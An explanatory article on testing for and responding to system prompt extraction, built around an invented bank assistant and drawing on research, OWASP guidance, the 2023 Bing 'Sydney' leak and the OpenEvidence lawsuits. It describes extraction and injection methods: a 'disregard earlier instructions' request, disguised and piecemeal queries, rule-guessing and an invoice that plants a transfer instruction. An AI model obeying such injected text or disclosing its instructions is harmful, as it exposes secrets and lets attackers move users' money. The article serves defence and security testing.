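# Testing for system prompt extraction and responding to a leak

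## What a system prompt is and how it leaks

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an application's developer places before the user's messages to a large language model. It sets the model's role and tone in that application, the requests it should refuse, and the other software it can operate. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng et al., 2026) compares the system prompt to the core program logic of ordinary software, with the model as the engine that runs it. Users normally do not see the system prompt, but they can often get the model to disclose it, so organisations that build on language models test for disclosure before launch and plan how to respond to a leak.

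Here is an invented system prompt for a bank's chat assistant:

> You are the assistant of Example Bank. Be polite and brief, and do not joke about money.
>
> Customers may transfer at most £2,000 a day in this chat.
>
> To send money, call the tool `make_transfer`.
>
> The access key for the payment system is EB-EXAMPLE-4471.

A stranger who obtained this text would learn little from the tone rule, which any customer notices within a minute, or from the transfer limit, which is probably on the bank's website. The tool name would be more useful to an attacker because it shows what the assistant can operate. Leaking the access key is much more serious because whoever holds it may be able to reach the payment system without going through the assistant.

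Some developers write keys into their system prompts. Yang and colleagues found a popular travel-planning application whose system prompt contained the developer's key to a mapping service, and 1.6% of the leaking applications they studied exposed similar secrets. The standard advice is to keep such secrets out of the prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, goes further and says nobody should treat the prompt itself as a secret.

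### What the model receives

The system prompt is only part of what the application sends to the model. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether the account has enough for £1,500 in rent. The application gathers the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message. It may add a page on transfers from the bank's help files (a retrieved document) and the account balance that another program has just returned (a tool result). It labels each piece with a role, such as system, user or tool, and joins the pieces into one long text. It repeats this process each time the customer sends a message, always putting the system prompt first.

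The model processes that text, including the system prompt, as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases. A programmer can pass a user's input to a database in a way that prevents the database from ever running it as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they predict each token from all the text before it, including both the bank's rules and the customer's messages.

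What makes a model follow the bank over the customer is training. Developers of models call the intended order of priority the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the version that OpenAI trains into its models: system first, then developer, then user, then tool. (In that scheme the system message comes from the model's provider, and the bank's prompt would travel one rank down, as a developer message.) They also state the rule exactly. Start with $B_0$, the set of every response the model could give. Go through the roles from the highest rank down, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that role $i$ permits. Then

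$$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i \text{ if that set is not empty; otherwise } B_i = B_{i-1}.$$

A lower-ranking instruction counts only if a response can satisfy both it and everything ranked above it. If the bank's prompt forbids revealing the key and a customer asks for the key, no response can satisfy both, so the customer's request doesn't count. A request for an answer in Welsh conflicts with nothing ranked above it, so the customer should get an answer in Welsh.

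But this calculation only describes the behaviour that trainers aim for and partly achieve; no program carries it out while the assistant is running. Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking instruction, scored the responses with short programs, and rewarded GPT-5-Mini for keeping to the hierarchy. Its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. These are good results, but the model still doesn't keep to the hierarchy every time, as it would if a program enforced the rule.

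Other models show the same dependence on training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained models to carry out a text-processing instruction in the system message and not a rival one in the user message. This training raised the rate of resisting such conflicts by 34.3 percentage points for the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. In one of the paper's examples of a wrong response, the model applies the user's operation to the system message and prints the result, which is also a small leak.

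*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) attributes the limits of this training to how models represent roles internally. The researchers built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role it is assigning to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that the classifiers would learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested them on a short conversation about gardening and found that the assigned role depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on its label. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% when labelled as coming from the user.

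Across 1,000 attempts to make a model send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences work by memorising known attacks. That may be too strong, since the gains that Guo and colleagues report carried over to attacks they had kept out of training. Either way, the bank has a model that usually, but not always, gives the system prompt priority, which is not reliable enough for a security control.

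### Extraction, injection and jailbreaking

Prompt extraction means getting a model or application to disclose its system prompt, word for word or in substance. Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. Jailbreaking targets a model's safety restrictions to obtain harmful output it would otherwise refuse to produce. An attacker who gets the access key from the bank's assistant has extracted part of the prompt, while one who hides text in an invoice so that the assistant calls `make_transfer` has carried out an injection. An attacker who gets the assistant to write hate speech has jailbroken it, but may not know what the system prompt contains.

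Researchers disagree about how jailbreaking, prompt injection and system prompt leakage relate. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) classes jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection, and a leaked prompt as one possible outcome of an injection. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as distinct objectives, where one technique may help with another but success at one does not establish success at another. The second view is more useful for testing a product, because a bank that has checked its assistant against every harmful request it can think of has learned very little about whether the assistant will recite its instructions.

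*IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats injection, unauthorised extraction and jailbreaking as failures of the instruction hierarchy if the model's behaviour conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. Example Bank's prompt doesn't forbid disclosure, so a model that recites it to a customer violates no higher-ranking instruction, and training the model to follow the hierarchy perfectly would not prevent the leak.

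Many developers instruct the model not to disclose its system prompt, but this doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Yang and colleagues got more than 80% of 1,200 commercial applications to leak, and about 52% of the developers of those that leaked had written some instruction against disclosure. To find out why the instructions failed, the researchers examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. As the model began its response to an extraction attempt, attention shifted away from the protective instruction and towards the attacker's message.

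### The routes by which a prompt leaks

A system prompt leaks most directly when a user asks for it and the model prints it in one reply. The user may ask openly or disguise the request, for example as a translation or a story.

Other attackers collect the prompt in pieces. Nayan and colleagues describe conversations in which no single question looks suspicious. A user asks about the assistant's guidelines, then for a clarification, then for the exact wording of something it has just mentioned. Each reply reveals a little, and the attacker puts the pieces together afterwards. Nayan and colleagues count the result as leakage whether it is a word-for-word copy, a near copy or a paraphrase with the same meaning. A filter that looks for exact sentences from the prompt can therefore miss a leak that would still be useful to a competitor.

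Attackers can also learn the rules without the model disclosing any wording. A customer who asks the bank's assistant to send £1,900, then £2,000, then £2,001 will find the transfer limit by the third message. According to OWASP's entry on system prompt leakage, attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the application and watching the results. This works because the assistant acts on its rules in front of the customer. Its behaviour doesn't reveal a random string like the access key, so an attacker has to get the string itself.

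Attackers can also plant instructions in a document and wait for the application to retrieve it. The person chatting with the assistant may then be innocent. Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 incident involving Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service. A message planted in a public channel caused the assistant to leak messages from a victim's private channels through a malicious link. A system prompt could leak the same way because it sits in the same stream of text. For Example Bank, the planted document might be an invoice that a customer uploads in good faith.

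A system prompt can also leak in three ways that don't involve the model. If the bank's mobile app assembles the prompt on the customer's phone, anyone who unpacks the app can read it. A bug in the interface can also expose the prompt, for instance through an error message that displays the whole request. Finally, people can leak it, as when an employee pastes it into a support ticket or a contractor keeps a copy after the job ends. Questioning the chatbot won't reveal these weaknesses, so a bank that tests only its chatbot will miss them. These leaks also expose the exact text, whereas a prompt extracted from the model may be partly made up.

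### The Bing Chat leak of 2023

The best-known early case showed that last problem clearly. In February 2023, Microsoft released a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Business Insider's *The GPT-powered Bing chatbot may have just revealed its secret alias* (2023) reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford computer science student, tried the chatbot within days, guessing that it had some kind of prompt. Liu told it to disregard its earlier instructions and asked about the text that came before the conversation. The chatbot gave its codename as Sydney. When Liu pressed it about the name, it replied, "I'm sorry, I cannot disclose the internal alias 'Sydney'", repeating the name it was refusing to disclose. After repeated requests, it listed its rules.

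The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* described the method as prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison had given the weakness that name after the data scientist Riley Goodside demonstrated it on GPT-3 in September 2022. The article counted more than 30 rules, including one that told Sydney not to reveal its name, but warned that the chatbot might have invented everything.

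That was a fair worry, because Business Insider put Liu's exact questions to the chatbot and got different answers, and outsiders had no original to compare them with. But TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* recounts that Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, also got Bing to return what looked like its rules. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real, the technology site BGR reported.

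Serpa and colleagues point to public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that hold the leaked system prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Devin. An organisation whose prompt appears there cannot expect to make it secret again.

### From the first test to monitoring

Unlike Liu's readers, an organisation has the original prompt to check an extracted copy against. Before launch, Example Bank can have its own staff try to extract the prompt and compare the output with the real text. If the result is good enough, the bank releases the assistant. It tests again whenever it changes the prompt, the model or the tools, because any of these can affect how reliably the model follows its instructions. If the prompt still leaks, the bank assesses what got out and what an attacker could do with it, which is far more for the access key than for the tone rule.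 It then rotates the prompt, which means replacing it and any secrets in it with new versions, and monitors the assistant and the payment system for attacks that use the leaked information.

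## The view that a prompt should be treated as public

Because a prompt can leak in so many ways, an organisation can choose to write one that would do no harm if it leaked. This means designing the product as though every customer, competitor and attacker had already read the prompt. The organisation doesn't have to publish the prompt, although a few companies do.

### OWASP's argument

In its 2025 entry, OWASP tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. These are separate mistakes, and Example Bank has made both. It treats the prompt as a secret by storing the access key there, and uses it as a security control by relying on one sentence to stop customers sending more than £2,000 a day.

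OWASP argues that the underlying fault in both cases is the system's design, not the leak. If a thief gets the key through the chatbot, the bank's mistake was to put the key where the model could print it. If a customer gets past the limit, the mistake was to let a language model decide who may move how much money. Customers can exploit the second mistake without seeing the prompt, perhaps by arguing the model out of the limit or by opening a second chat, where the model has no record of what they sent in the first. Hiding the prompt wouldn't stop them, and they can find the limit by trial and error anyway.

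OWASP lists four kinds of exposure:

- **Sensitive functionality.** The prompt may contain keys or user tokens, or name the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker choose a method of attack.
- **Internal rules.** OWASP's example also happens to be a bank chatbot, with limits of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans.
- **Filtering criteria.** An example is an instruction to refuse any request for information about another user.
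- **Permissions and roles.** A prompt might mention that administrators can modify user records, which gives an attacker a role to aim for.

OWASP isn't entirely consistent about the second of these. It says that the prompt isn't a secret, but soon afterwards says that organisations should keep internal rules confidential and that knowing the $5,000 limit lets attackers exceed it. Knowing the limit lets an attacker exceed it only if nothing except the model enforces it, and in that case the bank has a problem whether or not the prompt leaks.

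The four mitigations all make an application depend less on the model or its prompt. Developers should keep keys, database names and permission structures in systems that the model can't read directly. Where they need strict control of behaviour, such as detecting harmful content, they should use separate software instead of the prompt. They should have an independent program inspect the model's output rather than rely on the model's training. Finally, they should enforce permissions outside the model, with auditable checks that always give the same answer for the same input. Where an agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools) needs different levels of access for different tasks, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the access its task requires.

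OWASP (2026) broadened the entry in the edition of its list published on 3 August. As the security company Invicti explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else the application gives the model without showing the user. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. The entry ranks eighth of ten, one place lower than its predecessor, but this is weak evidence about how much harm leaks do, because three-quarters of the ranking's weight comes from a vote among practitioners and only the rest from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents.

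### Rewriting the bank's prompt

Example Bank should first move the access key to a secrets store, a service that holds keys in encrypted form and releases them only to approved programs. When the model calls `make_transfer`, the program behind that tool fetches the key, contacts the payment system and returns the result. The model never receives the key, so nobody can extract it from the prompt. The bank should also cancel the old key, since it can't be sure who has already seen it.

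The transfer limit moves into the payment program's code, so the model no longer decides whether a transfer is allowed. Suppose a customer who paid £1,500 in rent this morning asks to send another £600. The program adds the two amounts, gets £2,100 and rejects the transfer, even if the customer has persuaded the model that the limit doesn't apply. The sentence about the limit can stay in the prompt so that the assistant can explain the rule to customers, but accidentally deleting it wouldn't let anyone send more money.

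The tool name has to stay, because the model can't call a tool it has no information about. The bank should instead make the payment program take the customer's identity from the banking app login and never from the conversation, so that a message claiming to come from another customer can't move that customer's money.

SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security training company, describes a similar mistake in a support chatbot. The chatbot's prompt contains a rule that sends users with the tier code GOLD_42A to a premium agent, and an attacker who learns the code impersonates one of those users. This works only if the application accepts the attacker's claim without checking the customer's tier in its own records.

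The tone rule can stay as it is. The bank ends up with this:

> You are the assistant of Example Bank. Be polite and brief, and do not joke about money.
>
> Customers may transfer at most £2,000 a day in this chat. The payment system enforces this limit. If it refuses a transfer, explain why.
>
> To send money, call the tool `make_transfer`.

The bank could put this text on its website. A stranger would learn the name of one tool and very little else.

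### Companies that publish their prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in August 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported that the company hoped to help developers and the public better understand how the models work, and that experts saw the move as an attempt to gain an edge over competitors such as OpenAI. VentureBeat's *Anthropic releases AI model system prompts, winning praise for transparency* reported that Anthropic had committed to keep publishing the prompts.

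Anthropic still publishes its system prompts, but it leaves a good deal out. Simon Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) drew on leaked instructions for Claude's tools that Anthropic hadn't included. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gave one version of the core prompt for each current model. Claude uses that version in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use versions that Anthropic doesn't publish there. The page didn't include this warning in March. The published updates also don't apply to the API, the service through which other developers build on Claude.

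xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, started publishing after an embarrassment. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation, and it began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI told the public that the change had bypassed its normal review, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reported. In a statement carried by IT-Online, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where people could review every change and comment on it.

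This didn't work well for long. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and Grok's account later posted an explanation that attributed them to several lines in its prompt, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line had never appeared in the published prompts, and urged xAI to update the repository automatically instead of by hand. xAI, now called SpaceXAI on GitHub, still keeps the repository public, but as of September 2026 it had last updated it on 18 November 2025, so the repository is a poor guide to Grok's current instructions.

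Few other large developers publish anything comparable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed system prompts for their frontier systems. Willison's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (April 2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. Coding tools can be more open. Mistral released the source code of its Vibe coding agent, where Willison found the main prompts in separate, readable files.

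Anthropic's experience shows that a company can publish the core instructions of a major assistant for more than two years and stay in business. It is weaker evidence about agents, because Anthropic has withheld material that includes tool instructions, which would help an attacker more than guidance on tone.

### The users' interest in seeing the instructions

Another reason to publish a prompt, apart from security, is to let users see what it says. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) observes that system prompts directly affect users, who typically can't see them. If Example Bank told its assistant to recommend the bank's own loans whenever a customer mentioned debt, the customer would have good reason to want to know.

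AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* raises the same concern about assistants with far more influence. It describes a hypothetical Grok that subtly guides users towards Elon Musk's opinions without their noticing, and a hypothetical ChatGPT that responds to a sad user by suggesting a particular company's drug. The group doesn't expect OpenAI to do anything so blatant, but it would be more confident if OpenAI had to show its instructions.

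Developers who build on these models have a similar interest. In August 2025 Willison found signs that GPT-5 received a hidden prompt from OpenAI even when developers supplied their own through the API. Willison wanted OpenAI to document it, since developers can't fully account for a model's behaviour without knowing everything it has received.

Publishing the prompt wouldn't rule out hidden persuasion, because a company could train the same tendencies into the model. AI Futures Project therefore also wants companies to publish their specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. Users would still have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use, and the missing line in Grok's repository gives them reason to doubt it. Extraction is one of the few ways outsiders can check. In a since-deleted post that Willison preserved, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that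 the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

*Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions now require or encourage disclosure in specific contexts. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include the system prompt in a report on the model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it helps regulators more than users.

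### What this means for testing and rotation

An organisation that treats its prompt as public starts testing by reading it. SecureFlag recommends checking the system prompt, the developer's other instructions and the tool definitions for credentials, internal roles and confidential data. The organisation then confirms that something outside the model enforces every rule that matters for security.

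At Example Bank, a text search would find the access key in seconds. Checking the transfer limit takes more work. The bank gives its testers the full prompt and asks them to try to send more than £2,000 in a day, first through the assistant and then by sending requests directly to the payment program. If they succeed, the bank delays the release, even if nobody has extracted any of the prompt.

Extraction tests are still useful because the reviewers may have read a template that differs from the text the running application assembles. A test could reveal a key that another program inserts later. But if the testers recover only the cleaned prompt, the bank has no reason to delay the release.

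The same reasoning makes prompt rotation mostly unnecessary. If the cleaned prompt leaks, the bank gains nothing by rewording its tone rule, because the rule didn't need protecting and the new wording could leak just as easily. The bank must replace the access key immediately if the original prompt leaks, and it should put the new key in the secrets store, because a key in the new prompt could leak too.

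### Prompts that are harder to clean

Example Bank had only a few lines to sort through. A real agent's prompt may run to many pages, describe dozens of tools, and include rules that nobody knows how to turn into code. Critics can fairly object that few such prompts will be as harmless as the bank's new one.

Tool descriptions are the obvious difficulty for this view. SecureFlag describes an attacker who extracts the tool schemas, the formal descriptions of each tool's name and inputs. The attacker gets no credentials and breaks no rule, but now has specific targets for a later prompt injection. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition also treats exposure as an amplifier of other risks.

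Even the bank's cleaned prompt has this weakness. An attacker who knows about `make_transfer` could hide a better instruction in an invoice, telling the assistant to send £1,900 to the attacker's account. The customer who uploads the invoice is logged in and the amount is under the limit, so neither of the bank's new checks would stop the payment.

The reply is that the bank should reduce what the model can do as well as what it can reveal. SecureFlag advises developers to expose only the tools and inputs that each task needs, and to keep hints about roles and authorisation out of the descriptions. The bank could have one agent read invoices without access to `make_transfer`. It could also require customers to confirm each new payee on a screen that the model doesn't control. When OWASP announced the new edition, Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, similarly advised assuming that AI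 will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. This reply is convincing in the invoice case because a confirmation screen also protects customers from an attacker who merely guesses the tool's name.

This view is less convincing for rules that lose their value once people know them. Suppose the bank tells its assistant to ask extra questions when a customer mentions that a caller advised them to move their savings. A fraudster who read this rule could coach victims not to mention the call. The bank could move the rule to a separate fraud-detection program that reads the conversation and triggers holds on transfers. But the bank would have to build and maintain this second system, and fraudsters could still learn something from which payments went through. If the bank leaves the rule in the prompt, it has a reason to keep the prompt confidential.

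## The view that a prompt should be kept confidential

The bank's fraud rule is useful only while fraudsters don't know about it. Some developers argue more broadly that a prompt's wording can be worth protecting even after they have removed every key from it and moved every limit into code. They are mostly thinking of products whose value lies largely in the instructions.

### What the text is worth to a competitor

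Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, argue that the system prompt is often a greater competitive advantage than the model, because many companies build on the same few models. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, call the prompt the "secret sauce" that turns a general model into a specialised product. They also point to marketplaces that sell good prompts, which give people a financial reason to steal them.

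Suppose a company sells an assistant that marks school essays. Its staff spent months with teachers working out which mistakes to ignore in a first draft and which sample comments lead to useful marking, and put the results into four pages of instructions. A rival who extracts those pages and gives them to the same model could reproduce most of the product the same day.

In their study of commercial applications, Yang and colleagues report that every leaked prompt contained the core task instructions and operating rules, which they judged enough to reconstruct or clone the application's functions. In 4.7% of cases, the leak also exposed material from the application's knowledge base, including private documents.

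But two of the six platforms in the study, OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, mainly host applications that depend almost entirely on their prompts. These applications are the easiest products to copy. A rival who obtained Example Bank's prompt would still need to run a bank to offer the same service.

### What the text shows an attacker

A leaked prompt can also help an attacker. About 5% of the leaking applications exposed details of their workflows, such as how they called tools and what inputs those tools took. Another 0.8% exposed internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections. An attacker who knows exactly what an assistant will refuse can write a request that falls just outside the rule.

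Yang and colleagues also cite a reported vulnerability in Windsurf, a coding agent. Attackers could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool for reading web addresses, and then steal configuration files. The fault was in the tool, as people who think prompts should be public would point out. But developers don't find every such fault before attackers do, and keeping the prompt confidential may give them more time to look.

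### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

In the United States, a company that keeps its prompt confidential may also be able to sue someone who takes it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. A company that publishes its prompt would struggle to meet either condition.

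In February 2025, OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie under this law in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence runs an AI service that answers doctors' questions from medical research. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida and then, in November 2024, sent the chatbot dozens of messages designed to extract its system prompt, many of them disguised as medical questions.

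OpenEvidence also claimed computer fraud, breach of contract and violations of copyright law. But the lawyers and law professors Bloomberg Law consulted found the trade-secret claim the most interesting (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025).

To show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect the prompt, OpenEvidence said that it encrypted its code, trained the model to resist extraction, prohibited extraction in its terms of use and banned accounts that attempted it. It also said that every employee and consultant signed a confidentiality agreement, and that only the handful of employees who worked on the prompt could see it.

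Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (June 2025) argues first that OpenEvidence never identified a secret. OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel", but hadn't shown the text to the judge, even under seal. It also hadn't explained why this prompt deserved protection when companies such as Anthropic publish theirs.

Pathway's other main argument was that it hadn't obtained anything. OpenEvidence's complaint quoted Mullie's messages but left out the chatbot's replies, which Pathway described as variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." The Act covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and Pathway argued that a failed attempt is none of these. OpenEvidence did allege that Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", meaning it suspected this but had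 no direct proof.

If Pathway was right about the law, companies may have difficulty suing over their prompts. If an assistant refuses every request for its prompt, nobody has taken anything, and if it reveals the prompt easily, the other side can argue that the company didn't protect it properly.

The court never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, a larger company that runs a network for doctors, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence withdrew the case "without prejudice" on 23 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). This meant OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and it planned to pursue its allegations in a suit it had already filed against Doximity.

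That suit also relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act at first, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, an article on the legal news site Legal.io. OpenEvidence amended its complaint on 29 October 2025 to add Pathway. In a quarterly report, Doximity (2026) lists the claims in the new version as computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property), with no trade secrets claim. On 22 January 2026 the court dismissed the trespass claim and let OpenEvidence's other claims continue.

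The court paused the case for mediation in June, and Hughes (2026) reported the settlement on 20 October in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. OpenEvidence had already settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

The lawsuits didn't establish whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. Rutledge (2025) asks whether details can still qualify if a model freely gives them out. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, note that the Pathway case also left open which protective measures count as reasonable. They compare a successful extraction to injecting someone with truth serum, which makes the attacker's conduct sound plainly improper, but a defendant would probably compare it to asking a shop assistant a question and getting an answer.

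The January ruling gives companies slightly more legal support. It allowed claims to proceed based on how people accessed the platform and what terms they had agreed to, so a company may be able to sue over an extraction attempt without proving that its prompt is a trade secret. The support is modest because a court at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

### Test results and logs as evidence

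Massachusetts courts will probably keep asking whether an owner placed tangible contractual and technical limits on the information, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the legal guide that contains Gershenson and Pope's article. An organisation that might sue therefore has a reason to keep records of its extraction tests, because the records could show that it tried to protect the prompt, found weaknesses and fixed them.

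These records can also hurt the organisation. If the essay company's testers extracted the full prompt in half of their attempts and the company launched the next day anyway, a defendant could use the report against the company.

Given Pathway Medical's arguments against OpenEvidence, the company should also save a dated copy of every version of the prompt and note which parts it considers secret and why, so that it can identify what someone took. It should log the assistant's replies as well as the users' messages, because only the replies show whether an extraction attempt succeeded. It should also make users click to accept its terms. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms weren't an enforceable contract, partly because unregistered visitors never had to accept them.

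How a company responds to an extraction attempt also matters. In December 2024, OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter demanding that it stop, and later sent a sample log of the messages. It also recorded that investigating and blocking the accounts had cost well over $5,000. Pathway disputed that these costs counted as damage under the computer fraud law, but without such records OpenEvidence would have had little to support its claim.

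### How vendors rate reports of leaks

The companies that host these applications don't agree on how serious a leak is. Yang and colleagues reported their findings to all six platforms, and all six acknowledged them. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and provided some bounty acknowledgments. The other four gave no formal rating.

OpenAI was one of those four. Yang and colleagues quote its public policy that model safety issues fit poorly in a bug bounty programme because they aren't separate bugs that a company can fix directly. This is a reason to handle such reports elsewhere, but it doesn't show that OpenAI considers leaks harmless. The policy is also about model safety in general, and some leaks can be fixed directly. If a researcher finds Example Bank's access key in the prompt, the bank can cancel the key within minutes.

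A platform's severity rating is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular leak matters. Alibaba rates prompt leaks as medium severity, but the essay company might lose its main advantage if its prompt leaked, while a developer with a two-line prompt would lose almost nothing.

### Declining and denying

An organisation can reasonably tell its assistant to keep its prompt confidential, but it shouldn't tell the assistant to deny having one. If a customer asks Example Bank's assistant for its instructions, the assistant can reply that it has some but can't share them. The customer then knows that the bank is shaping the answers. If the assistant replies that it has no instructions, the customer believes something false and has less reason to wonder why it keeps mentioning the bank's loans.

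Declining can give information away, though. Suppose the bank adds a program that replaces any reply containing part of the prompt with a refusal. A fraudster who suspects that the assistant has a rule about phone calls could write out a guess at the rule and ask the assistant to repeat it. The program would block the reply only if the guess was right, so the fraudster would learn from a refusal that the rule exists.

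Jiang and colleagues designed PromptKeeper to avoid this problem. When it detects a leak, it discards the reply and has the model write another using a dummy prompt with a similar structure but only general instructions. The attacker should be unable to tell a replacement reply from an ordinary one.

This is harmless if the customer asked about transfers and gets a slightly more generic answer. But if the customer sincerely asked what the assistant's instructions are, the model might recite the dummy prompt as if it were real. That would mislead the customer as a denial would, and perhaps more convincingly.

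The bank could instead have the assistant decline every request to repeat or confirm its instructions. If it did so consistently, a refusal would not reveal whether a customer's guess was right. The replies that Pathway described were similar, although "outside the scope" is less candid than admitting that the assistant has confidential instructions.

Even an honest refusal leaves customers unable to check whether the instructions work against them. The bank can largely solve this by telling them the substance of any instruction that affects their interests, such as one to recommend its own loans, while keeping the fraud rule and the exact wording confidential.

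### If secrecy fails so easily

One objection is that trying to keep a prompt confidential protects very little. Most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts, and an organisation wastes money if it spends it protecting a prompt that anyone can extract in an afternoon.

The objection is right about access keys and transfer limits but less convincing about the fraud rule. Most fraudsters who phone the bank's customers will never try to extract its prompt, and the rule still works against those who haven't read it. But that protection could disappear quickly if one person extracts the rule and posts it online.

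Secrecy can also be useful even if it only delays a competitor. If the essay company improves its prompt every month, a rival who extracted the March version will be selling an outdated product by June. The delay is much less useful to a company that rarely changes its prompt.

Extraction attempts also leave traces. OpenEvidence connected the messages to an account, demanded an explanation and blocked further access, even though it couldn't prove that Pathway had obtained anything.

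The Act doesn't require perfect secrecy either, only reasonable measures. But easy extraction could weaken a claim, because a defendant can argue that text any user can get by asking is readily ascertainable. The owner would have to persuade a court that asking in this way is improper, a question that OpenEvidence's lawsuits left open.

Confidentiality is therefore worth some effort for a prompt that took considerable work to write or contains rules that people could exploit, as long as a leak would not be disastrous. Under this view, the results of an extraction test can justify delaying a release even if the prompt contains no keys. If testers easily extract the essay company's four-page prompt, the company has good reason to strengthen its defences before customers and competitors can try.

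## The view that leaks should be expected and prepared for

Some security teams assume that their system prompt will leak eventually, because even strengthened defences can fail and a developer can add something sensitive to a prompt that has already been cleaned. These teams still test for extraction and keep keys out of the prompt, but they also decide in advance who will do what after a leak.

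### Why testing and cleaning may not be enough

Testing can show that a prompt leaks but not that it never will, because attackers may try messages the testers didn't think of. Better wording in the prompt can't guarantee secrecy either, because the model doesn't always follow its instructions.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption about computer systems in general in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide published by the US standards agency NIST. They warn that another incident is inevitable, and that organisations can't control attackers' methods or predict when it will come. When NIST published the previous edition in 2012, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition makes preparation part of everyday risk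 management.

Cleaning the prompt has limits too, because no team can be sure that what remains is useless to an attacker. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) describes attackers who extract a prompt to learn its constraints, then write injections that exploit weaknesses in them. Example Bank's reviewers would have to foresee every such use of every line. They would also have to repeat the review whenever the prompt changed, since a developer might add a test account number while investigating a bug and forget to remove it.

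People who would treat the prompt as public can rightly reply that a leak does little harm if the controls outside the model work. But the bank may be wrong about its controls, so it needs to check them quickly once an attacker has the prompt.

### What the general frameworks provide

NIST's guide is the most general of three frameworks a team could start from. Its recommendations on detecting and responding to incidents don't mention language models or system prompts, but they are still useful for matters common to all incidents, such as handling reports from outsiders, keeping evidence and deciding whom to notify.

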